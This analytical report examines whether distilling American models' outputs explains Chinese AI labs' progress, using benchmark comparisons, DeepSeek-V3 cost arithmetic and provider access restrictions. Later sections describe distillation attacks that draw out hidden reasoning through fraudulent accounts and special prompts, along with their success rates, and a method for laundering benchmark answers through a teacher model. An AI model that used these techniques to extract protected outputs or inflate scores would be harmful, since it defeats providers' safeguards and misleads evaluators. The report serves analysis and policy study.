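| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 26.6% | 29.7% | 29.4% | 35.9% | 40.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 46.4% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 58.6% | 62.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56.4% | 63.8% | 51.3% | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 81.4% | 79.8% | 70.2% | 76.0% | 73.3% |

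Inkling came out about five months after Moonshot described Kimi K2.5, its named teacher, and beat that model on 13 of the 15 text tests that Thinking Machines reported. GLM-5.2 beat Inkling on 12 of the 14 tests with scores for both models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 the day after Axios reported Inkling's debut.

NVIDIA describes Nemotron 3 Ultra as on a par with Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. But Kimi K2.6 beat Nemotron 3 Ultra on 13 of the 14 text tests that have scores for both models in a table by Thinking Machines, a competitor of NVIDIA.

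Computing power explains much of Olmo 3's shortfall. Ai2 trained it in about 56 days on 1,024 chips for roughly $2.75 million, using about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen3. Size doesn't explain the shortfalls of Inkling and NVIDIA's model. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, about as many as Kimi K2.6. NVIDIA's base model also outscored the DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 base models on most knowledge tests, although NVIDIA had trained it on synthetic questions modelled on public benchmarks.

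The developers' experience and aims probably matter more for these two. Inkling was Thinking Machines' first major training effort. A smaller version with less than a third of the parameters came close to it on many tests because the company had since improved its pre-training data and methods. Thinking Machines wanted a model that customers could adapt, and NVIDIA wanted one that runs fast. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports almost six times the output speed of GLM-5.1 in one setting.

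Another weakness of the comparison is that the Western groups trained mainly on outputs from Chinese models, while the Chinese labs are accused of training on outputs from Claude and GPT. The Western models may have fallen short because training on outputs is not enough, or because their teacher models were weaker.

Comparing each student with its own teacher avoids this problem. Llama-Nemotron remained behind R1 until NVIDIA added RL, and Olmo 3 still trailed Qwen3 when further training on Qwen3's traces stopped improving it. A Chinese lab training on Claude's outputs would probably reach the same limit, and would need its own chips and RL to go further.

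### Who may train on whose outputs

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone train on its outputs, and Alibaba released QwQ-32B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 so that developers could "explore, refine, and deploy" it, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid competitors from training on the outputs of their closed models. American companies that want to lawfully train an open model on another model's outputs therefore often choose a Chinese model.

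Sequoia Capital argues that American open developers are at a disadvantage. In its account, Chinese labs extract capabilities from American models without permission and publish the results, and Western companies then learn from those. Each step takes time, so the Western open model comes last. Sequoia wants American labs to sell training rights to approved companies, possibly for models some way behind the frontier, with metering and audits. It also warns that Western companies could lose access to new Chinese models, citing a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models.

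Sequoia says distillation accounts for a "meaningful share" of the Chinese advantage over American open models, but it offers no measurement. Sequoia invests in technology companies, many of which would benefit from cheaper access to good teacher models.

The handicap is real for a large company that a provider might sue, but smaller for researchers. Lambert says in Interconnects that no provider has acted against smaller model builders. Both academic projects used OpenAI's closed models for supporting work. Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the difficulty of coding questions, and Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write tests for checking code.

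Developers can also lawfully train on the outputs of an American model. NVIDIA used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120b for some of its search examples, though it kept only 21,700 of the 97,000 examples in that public dataset because the rest used sources not cleared for commercial use. GPT-oss is much weaker than the closed models, so Sequoia's complaint still holds for the most advanced agentic work. But Inkling needed its teacher models for only a small fraction of its training. Most of the rest was RL, which permission to use Claude would not have supplied.

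## What DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost leaves out

Distillation might hide some of the cost of developing Chinese models, as well as some of their lag behind American ones. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 for about $5.6 million, and many people concluded that a Chinese lab could match American models for very little money. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure "misleading" because it leaves out the "true cost" of data that DeepSeek obtained by distilling American models. Whether the omission matters depends on what the figure includes and what such data would have cost.

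### How DeepSeek calculated $5.576 million

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training. Each trillion took 180,000 hours on an H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, which makes 2,664,000 hours in all. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 hours, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

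$$(2{,}664{,}000 + 119{,}000 + 5{,}000) \times \$2 = \$5{,}576{,}000$$

On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, that is about 57 days of work.

In September 2025, the company reported a separate cost of $294,000 for R1. R1's training starts from V3-Base, so this cost comes on top of V3's, as Scientific American pointed out, but some headlines gave only the R1 figure. The table combines V3's costs with those in *DeepSeek-R1*.

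| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Two outside checks support the GPU-hours reported for V3. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that pre-training needed about 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and finds the reported hours "if anything high" for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. It predicts a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower price per GPU-hour. The dollar figure therefore depends heavily on that assumption.

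### Why the training run was cheap

V3 was cheap to train mainly because of design choices that DeepSeek has published. The most important is a "mixture of experts", which divides most of the network into small parts called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. *How DeepSeek Did It* puts the training computation at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. At the same cost per operation, pre-training a model like Meta's on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would have cost about $52 million.

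DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. In theory this doubles the speed compared with the usual 16-bit numbers, and in tests on two smaller models it changed the training error by less than 0.25%. DeepSeek saved more time by scheduling the work so that the chips computed and exchanged data at the same time. Otherwise they would have spent about as much time exchanging data as computing, because the experts are on different machines.

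Other changes helped the model learn more from the same text. In DeepSeek's tests, training a 229-billion-parameter model to predict two tokens ahead instead of one raised its score on the coding test HumanEval from 44.5% to 53.7%, but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 67.5% to 66.6%. A new way of spreading work among the experts raised a similar model's score on school mathematics from 70.7% to 74.5%.

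None of these methods needs a teacher model. Distillation could hardly have reduced the cost of pre-training, because Epoch AI finds that V3 was trained on about as much text as other models of its size, and a token costs the same to process whoever wrote it. But text from OpenAI's models could have made V3 better for the same money. V3-Base beat the Llama base model on most of the tests DeepSeek ran, scoring 61.6% to Llama's 49.0% on the MATH test, and better data may be part of the reason.

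The comparison with Llama also doesn't show that DeepSeek was more efficient than OpenAI, which has not published the size or design of GPT-4o.

### The research behind the run

DeepSeek says that the $5.576 million excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a system to measure its effect. The calculation covers only chip time, so it also leaves out salaries and anything DeepSeek paid for data. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that the official run never had to go back to an earlier point, but doesn't say whether DeepSeek had abandoned any previous runs. The $294,000 reported for R1 also leaves out preliminary experiments that DeepSeek ran on older chips with a 30-billion-parameter model.

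The omitted costs could easily exceed the published figure. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting 2,048 H800s for a year would cost about $36 million, and training V3 would take less than a sixth of that time. DeepSeek has not said how it used the rest, but Epoch AI reports that most computing at AI labs goes to experiments. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, outside estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

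The omissions also make comparisons with American companies unreliable. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared that figure, for R1, with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. This compares the cost of R1's last training stage with a loosely defined total for OpenAI's models. A fairer comparison would count all the computation used to train each model. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1, including V3-Base, and speculatively guesses ten times as many for OpenAI's o1. It considers many claims about R1's cheapness overstated.

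### Three meanings of the cost of distilled data

The agencies are right that DeepSeek's calculation leaves out the cost of distilled data, since it includes no data costs. But they don't estimate that cost, and most of the teacher models on their list came out too late to be used in the $5.576 million training run. They also don't define the data's "true cost", which could mean API fees, the cost of developing the teacher model, or the cost of the work that the data replaced.

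The API bill is the easiest to estimate. Suppose DeepSeek had bought all the data for R1's main round of SFT from OpenAI. This is hypothetical, because DeepSeek reports generating that data with its own models. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the dataset contained 6.4 billion tokens, and o1's launch price was $60 per million output tokens:

$$6{,}400\ \text{million tokens} \times \frac{\$60}{1\ \text{million tokens}} = \$384{,}000$$

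That token count is probably too high. The bill would be $240,000 at the roughly 4 billion tokens given in Epoch AI's April 2026 newsletter, and $259,000 at the 4.3 billion implied by the *DeepSeek-R1* paper.

The bill could still be larger, because DeepSeek generated several answers to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. A customer who discarded three of every four answers would pay about $1.5 million for 6.4 billion usable tokens. The bill could also be smaller, since the agencies say that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. In either case, the customer could not have bought full reasoning traces like those in R1's dataset, because OpenAI hid o1's.

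Adding $384,000 to the combined cost of V3 and R1 would raise it by less than 7%, and even $1.5 million would raise it by only about a quarter. Leaving out an API bill of this size would not make the published figure seriously misleading.

The teacher's development cost is far larger, more than $100 million if Altman's remark is a fair guide. But OpenAI would have spent that money whether or not DeepSeek existed, and it has many other customers to recover it from. A company that distills a model also gets only some of its text, and DeepSeek still had to pre-train V3 itself. Including the full cost of GPT-4o would therefore greatly overstate the cost of V3. The development cost still matters to the counterfactual lag, because if no American company had paid it, there would have been no American teacher to learn from.

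The cost of the work that the data replaced depends on how else a developer would have obtained similar data. The table compares three ways to obtain about 800,000 examples like those in R1's main SFT dataset.

| Source of the examples | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own models | $10,000 | Reported, not counting the cost of training those models |
| o1, through OpenAI's API | $240,000 to $384,000 | Hypothetical, at launch price |
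| Human experts | $40 million | Invented price of $50 per example |

A lab that already has a good reasoning model would spend far more buying the data than making it. The $294,000 that DeepSeek reports for all of R1's training is within the range of what the o1 data alone would have cost. A lab without such a model would save much by using o1 instead of experts, though the experts' examples might not be as useful. DeepSeek's researchers write that human solutions often leave out the steps where the writer checks or reconsiders the work, and that a model needs to see those steps.

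### The teacher that DeepSeek describes

DeepSeek says that it used distillation to train V3, but it names only its own models as teachers. V3's supervised fine-tuning dataset had 1.5 million examples. For mathematics, coding and logic puzzles, DeepSeek started with answers from an early, internal version of R1. These answers were accurate but long and badly formatted. DeepSeek used them to train a specialised model for each subject, and those models wrote the final examples. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, the older DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the answers and human annotators checked them.

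This partly fills a gap in DeepSeek's account of R1. DeepSeek reused some of V3's SFT data to train R1 but did not say there where the data came from. If the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* is complete, OpenAI's models did not write that data directly. V2.5 could still have learned from their outputs, and outsiders can't check whether it did. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, so the OpenAI answers in its web data would all predate o1.

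DeepSeek tested the effect of its reasoning data by training V2.5 with and without it. The data raised V2.5's score on the coding test LiveCodeBench from 31.1% to 37.4%, and on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 74.6% to 83.2%. It also made the mathematics answers about twice as long, which makes the model more expensive to use.

The $5.576 million almost certainly leaves out the cost of training this teacher. R1-Zero alone took 101,000 chip hours, so the 5,000 hours listed for V3's post-training could not have been enough to train a comparable model. The agencies' complaint therefore applies to the distillation that DeepSeek documents, although the missing cost is for a Chinese model.

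### What the cost says about catching up

Data that cost little could still have saved DeepSeek a lot of time. At $2 per GPU-hour, a week on V3's cluster costs about $688,000, so $384,000 worth of o1's answers would have paid for themselves if they saved just four days of experiments on the full cluster. For the same price, they might have saved months, for instance by showing DeepSeek's researchers what good solutions looked like before they had a working RL method.

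Followers can also avoid some research without using a teacher's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a rival within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details of its method. The rival scored 80.3% on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and may have needed only about half the computing power. The team knew little more than that the approach worked and roughly how DeepMind had designed it. DeepSeek had a similar advantage once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked.

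Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so training on American outputs doesn't seem to remove the need for experiments.

In December 2024, V3 was broadly level with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released seven months earlier. It did better on GPQA Diamond, with 59.1% to GPT-4o's 49.9%, and worse on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, with 24.9% to 38.2%. The hours reported for V3 imply that its training run took less than two of those seven months. Research, data preparation and waiting for chips could have filled the rest. American outputs might have shortened the research and data preparation, but the cost figure contains no information about any of this.

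DeepSeek's engineering had a more visible effect. On the same 2,048 chips, pre-training a model that needed as much computation per token as Llama 3.1 405B would have taken almost 18 months instead of 54 days. DeepSeek would surely have trained a smaller model rather than wait that long, so the design didn't save it 16 months. But without an efficient design, DeepSeek could not have trained such a capable model on that cluster in time, no matter how many US model outputs it had.

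## Whether distilled models score better on public benchmarks than they perform

A lab can use an American model's outputs to train its own model for a particular test. For example, SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in open-source software, and its questions are public. A lab could have Claude fix thousands of similar bugs, then train its own model on the fixes. The model's score would rise, and it might get better at fixing such bugs, but it might be no better at designing a new program. If Chinese labs do this more than American labs, lags calculated from public tests are too short.

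Gudibande and colleagues found a small version of this effect when they trained LLaMA on ChatGPT's outputs. Training on answers in a test's style improved LLaMA's score on that test, but imitating ChatGPT broadly did not.

Chinese models could also do unusually well on public tests without any distillation. Test questions and answers circulate online, so a lab can collect them by accident with its pre-training data. A lab can also practise for a test using only its own models and reinforcement learning. An article in Interconnects AI, Lambert's newsletter, presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed American labs do, because they want to appear close behind. But it calls the idea that overfitting alone explains the Chinese labs' standing "incredibly naive and incorrect".

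Developers who prioritize the skills customers pay for could produce a similar effect if popular tests happen to cover those skills. The scores would then be accurate for those skills but a poor guide to the model's other abilities.

### Test answers that pass from teacher to student

A student model can pick up test answers from a teacher trained on them, even if the student never trains on the test questions. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained a teacher on the questions and answers of GPQA Diamond, a public science test. They then used medical exam questions to distill the teacher into a tiny two-layer language model. The student scored 73.9% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's o1, although it had no real ability to reason about science. Without the teacher, it scored 25.8%, about the same as guessing. A lab could accidentally inflate its scores this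 way if it didn't know what its teacher had trained on. But this student learned from the teacher's probabilities, which an API customer usually can't get.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, also tested whether a teacher's benchmark training can raise a student's score through text alone. They trained a small Qwen model on GPQA questions, had it answer 3,000 general questions, and fine-tuned an even smaller Qwen model on those answers. The student's GPQA Diamond score rose from 26.3% to 31.3%. Answers from a teacher without the GPQA training left the score unchanged.

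Even lists of numbers raised the score, to 29.8% when the GPQA-trained teacher wrote them and to 28.3% when the other teacher did, so the teacher's knowledge of the test accounts for at most 1.5 points, or three of the 198 questions. Most of these results come from a single training run. Number lists would probably transfer nothing from Claude to a Chinese model, because earlier research found that such hidden signals pass only between models that share a base model.

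Test knowledge inherited from a teacher model is also unlikely to make the lag look too short. If Claude had been trained on the test questions, its own score would be inflated too, and in these experiments the students gained only part of their teachers' inflation. A Chinese model distilled from Claude would then look further behind Claude than it really was. It could look too close only to another American model that had not been trained on the questions. Inflation that shortens the measured lag therefore has to come mainly from what the Chinese labs do themselves, such as choosing prompts that resemble the tests.

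### The same models on public and unpublished tests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lets readers compare two Chinese models on both kinds of test. The table combines its results with those from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare costs.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
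| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 87% | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 74% | 75% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | Public | 90% | 97% | 99% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Public | 73% | 74% | 75% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Public | 32% | 32% | 39% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Unpublished | 41% | 44% | 42% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly unpublished | No score | 46% | No score | 63% |

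Z.AI places GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was released 19 days before GLM-5.2. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6, which was released more than four months before GLM-5.2.

The developers do not seem to have invented their scores. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA-Diamond result and, later, Z.AI's results on GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 AIME. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, however, CAISI used a prompt that Z.AI supplies for maths questions, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

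This pattern may not be specific to Chinese models, since GPT-5.4 mini shows it too. It scored within three points of DeepSeek V4 Pro on five of the six tests for which both have results. Like the Chinese models, it was close to Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond and far behind on PortBench. One possible explanation is that GPQA-Diamond has become so easy that it no longer separates good models from very good ones. Distillation could be another, since OpenAI has plausibly distilled its mini models from its larger ones.

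Both Chinese models trailed Opus 4.6 by a wide margin on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose questions are public, so secret questions do not explain all the weak results. PortBench also differs from SWE-Bench Verified in the work it requires, because rewriting a whole program usually takes longer than repairing one fault. UK AISI found a similar weakness in open-weight models on long simulated cyberattacks, but could not tell whether the models lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long task going.

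### The difference in months

*How far behind are open models?* has the most direct comparison of lags on public and private tests. It measures how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already passed on each test. DeepSeek's R1, for example, passed several scores 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. From about 110 such intervals, the paper estimates that open models are four to six months behind on public tests and eight to 10 months behind on private ones. Using only Chinese open models gave almost the same result.

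The difference of about four months is the right kind of figure for the inflation term in the counterfactual lag formula, because each interval compares open and closed models on the same test.

The estimate could still be too high. All three reasoning tests in the comparison are private, so the difference may partly reflect weaker reasoning. Evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some closed models may also have had an advantage on private tests, because OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. But the estimate could also be too low, because labs can practise for the kinds of task that private tests contain, and the authors suspect that the gap on real-world work is larger still.

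Kimi K3's scores show how much the choice of tests matters, even without comparing public and private tests. Moonshot published results on 35 tests. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work. None tested cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long documents, and the analysis found no serious maths or pure reasoning tests.

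On the main Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems, Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind. On a preliminary version of the ECI, calculated from Epoch AI's results and some of Moonshot's, it was 5.3 months behind. Kimi K3 also scored lower on FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. If the fitted trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

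| Models | Shorter lag | Longer lag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months, tests DeepSeek reported | 8 months, CAISI's tests | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 months, Artificial Analysis index | 5.3 months, preliminary ECI | 3.8 months |
| Open models | 4 to 6 months, public tests | 8 to 10 months, private tests | About 4 months |

The six-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro partly reflects selective publication of results. The 3.8-month figure for Kimi K3 mostly reflects how two indexes weight skills differently, and both indexes include public tests. Only the last row of the table comes close to measuring score inflation. Part of the difference in that row probably reflects real differences in skill, so a correction of one to four months seems reasonable for a lag measured only on public tests. Epoch AI's seven-month average needs a smaller correction because the ECI includes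 some private tests.

These differences also can't show how much of the inflation comes from distillation. The Kimi K3 analysis lists distillation as one possible reason for rapid Chinese progress on the Artificial Analysis index. It also suggests that the index covers skills that labs can easily improve with RL, that following is easier than leading, and that Moonshot and Z.AI may have been lucky.

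### Whether Chinese developers overstate their scores

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research fellowship programme SPAR, tests a related suspicion, that Chinese developers report unusually flattering results. It compares developers' scores with those that independent evaluators obtained for the same model on the same test. In 194 such pairs, the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6).

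The difference between American and Chinese developers was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). If there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least this large 29% of the time. A rank-based test in *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gave a p-value of 0.13. Both values are above the usual threshold of 0.05, though a real difference could be too small to detect with 194 pairs.

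Epoch AI found even closer agreement on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1, and Epoch measured 71.7%. For Qwen 3, Alibaba reported 71.1% and Epoch measured 70.7%. Epoch checked eight models, each from a different developer, and found no significant difference between any model's published score and Epoch's measurement.

This is good evidence against the idea that Chinese developers misreport their results much more than American developers do. But it is little help in judging whether training has inflated those results, because the developer and the evaluator use the same questions. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has memorised the answers to another 10. The developer and the evaluator would both give it 70%, so SPAR's method would find no discrepancy, although the score is 10 points too high. SPAR's *How We Built This* acknowledges that the method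 cannot detect training on test questions or distillation.

The method has other weaknesses. SPAR used a language model to match the names of models and tests across three databases, and only 15 tests had enough data to compare. Its own audit found 27 problems, including a bias towards reasoning models and arbitrary thresholds for outliers. The website's example of a matched pair is Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, whose two GPQA Diamond scores differ by 0.2 points. The website describes this gap as typical of the average discrepancy, but the average is 25 times larger.

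SPAR also found that the American lead varies almost fivefold depending on the measure. The lead was 6.8% on the Artificial Analysis index, 3–5% on the ECI and 1.4% on a score that Donahue calculated from independent results. Donahue attributes the low figure to removing self-reported scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and its index shows the largest lead.

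Percentages are a poor way to compare these measures. Adding 100 points to every model's ECI score would make the American lead a smaller percentage, even though the models and the lag in months would stay the same.

### The "select benchmarks" claim

The White House memo of 23 April 2026 said distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026) responded a day later in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, with results from ten unpublished cybersecurity tasks. Each task required a model to find and exploit a real vulnerability that Lebovic's team had already discovered. One of these vulnerabilities allowed an attacker to take over accounts at a major American bank.

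Z.AI's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both did better on these tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, the model GLM 5.1 had allegedly learned from. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because the vulnerabilities were not public. The earlier Qwen 3.5 fits the memo's description much better, because it scored well on public benchmarks but badly on Lebovic's tasks.

Lebovic's results show that a model can outperform its alleged teacher on tasks that nobody could have copied from a public test. But ten tasks of one kind can't show how often this happens. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM 5.1, and if Anthropic's safeguards made Opus 4.6 refuse some of the steps, the comparison would understate what Opus 4.6 can do. In CAISI's tests, which cover more kinds of cybersecurity work, the newer GLM-5.2 did only about as well as Opus 4.6.

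Kimi K3 had the opposite result when UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The American models could run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 could not in any.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain this. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced cyberattacks, so a dataset of Claude's outputs would contain few examples of them. A model trained on that dataset could match Claude in ordinary programming and still be poor at cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI also turned off the American models' system-level safeguards for the test, so they measured skills that a customer could not easily have collected examples of.

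If this explanation is right, students should be weakest where their teachers refuse to answer. The evidence for this is mixed. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 did well on short, well-defined tasks, including browser exploitation and attacks on a program's memory. GLM 5.1's success on Lebovic's tasks doesn't fit the prediction well either. Kimi K3 may instead fail at advanced attacks because Moonshot put little effort into them, or because they are the hardest tasks.

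### Tests that would separate the causes

CNAS points out that strength in science and coding combined with weakness on abstract puzzles fits both distillation and ordinary commercial priorities. PortBench tests rewriting programs in another language, which companies pay for, so models from a lab that had concentrated on useful coding skills should do well on it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored poorly, which suggests that commercial priorities are not the whole explanation, though the labs may have concentrated on other kinds of coding.

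New questions can reveal more, as long as they test the same skill at the same difficulty. NVIDIA's results for Llama-Nemotron give a rough example, because they include the AIME competitions of both 2024 and 2025. After imitation training, NVIDIA's model scored 14 points lower on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones. The drop was 10 points for R1 itself and only eight for NVIDIA's model after RL. This pattern would be expected if imitation prepared the model better for familiar problems than for new ones. But each year has only 30 problems, so the four-point difference between the imitation-trained model's drop and R1's is little more than one problem.

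A larger version of this comparison could separate several of the causes, since they predict different results.

| Cause of a high public score | New questions in the same format | Different tasks that need the same skill |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Score falls | Score falls |
| Practice on similar tasks, with or without a teacher | Score falls little | Score falls |
| Product priorities | Score holds | Score holds |

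To see whether a teacher model makes the problem worse, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in their training data. They could train three copies of an open model by the same amount. One would learn from an American model's solutions to tasks that resemble a public test, the second from a Chinese model's equally accurate solutions to the same tasks, and the third from the American model's solutions to a broad mix of tasks. They would then evaluate all three on the public test, new questions in the same format, and different tasks that need the same skill.

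If the first two copies did equally badly outside the public test and the third did better, practice on similar tasks would be causing the inflation, and cutting off American outputs would do little to reduce it. If the first copy did worse than the second, the American outputs themselves would be adding to the inflation. The experiment would cost far less than repeating a frontier training run if researchers used a small model, as Guha and colleagues did for OpenThoughts, though the results might not hold for a model as large as Kimi K3.

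## Whether access restrictions have lengthened the lag

American providers have several times made their outputs harder for Chinese developers to obtain. Each restriction is a natural experiment, an event that changes one condition at a known date without researchers arranging it. These events are useful because outsiders can't train the same Chinese frontier model with and without American outputs and compare the results. If distillation saves Chinese labs several months, the lag should grow some time after a restriction that works. If the lag doesn't grow after a restriction, either the outputs didn't help much or Chinese labs kept getting them.

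### The restrictions since 2024

OpenAI did not offer its services in China, but many developers there could use its API until 9 July 2024, when it began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported places. Microsoft kept offering OpenAI's models to business customers in China through its Azure cloud. The bulk extraction that Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw took place that autumn, so the block had not kept everyone out.

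| Date | Provider | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI | Blocks API traffic from China |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | Launches o1, which shows users only a summary of its reasoning |
| May 2025 | Google, Anthropic | Switch from full reasoning traces to summaries |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Bars Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Announces stricter account checks, detection software and information sharing |
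| June 2026 | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5 with interventions against distillation |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Reports that distillers now collect 90–99% less data |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Reports that one method of extracting reasoning almost never works on GPT-6.2 Astra |

Hiding a model's reasoning affects every customer, unlike blocking a country. A Chinese lab that gets an account through a reseller therefore still sees only the reasoning summary, unless it finds a prompt that reveals more.

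Anthropic's earlier rule restricted access by the customer's location, so a Beijing company could open an account through a subsidiary in Singapore, where Anthropic sells Claude. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies controlled from unsupported regions, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. The Singapore subsidiary therefore lost access, as did any company it wholly owned in Europe. An American company with a small Chinese shareholder and no Chinese control could remain a customer, as could a European company that employs Chinese engineers.

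The ownership rule removed a lawful way to buy Claude's outputs. It had much less effect on labs already using false accounts, which hide the owner as well as the location. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of resellers that kept American models available in China. Anthropic's largest counts of Chinese distillation, including at least 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, date from May to July 2026, well after the rule.

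In February 2026, Anthropic said it had tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the categories in which people had most often set up fraudulent accounts. It also said it had built software to detect prompts meant to draw out a model's reasoning, and was sharing technical indicators with other labs and cloud companies.

In June, Anthropic added protections inside the model with Fable 5. It described visible interventions against distillation attempts and hidden ones against people using Claude to develop competing models (quoted in Willison 2026). The hidden ones make Claude less effective without the user being told, for example by modifying the prompt. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A lab could therefore keep collecting outputs without knowing that some had become less useful, so exchange counts after June are an even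 poorer guide to what the labs gained.

### How much the 2026 safeguards cut off

Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that early evidence suggests new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim from the company, that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". This is the same reduction, but applied only to reasoning. If the narrower claim is right, labs may still be collecting plenty of finished answers and code.

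Even the broader version would leave some data to train on. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have left about 15 million, close to the total that Anthropic reported for three companies in February, and a 99% cut would have left about 1.5 million. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the lower end of Lambert's assumption, that is about 150 billion and 15 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in Olmo 3's whole SFT dataset. These token counts are probably overestimates, but a large lab could still plausibly compensate for a 90% cut by choosing its prompts more carefully, though a 99% cut would hurt it much more.

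OpenAI's figure concerns a single kind of attack. According to 自由時報's *OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, the attack succeeded in 54% of OpenAI's internal tests on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts are independent, the average number needed for one success is 1/*p*:

$$\frac{1}{0.54} \approx 1.9 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{0.002} = 500$$

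Each trace would therefore require about 270 times as many requests, and the failed ones would make the accounts easier to spot. A lab could still look for another kind of attack that OpenAI's figure doesn't cover.

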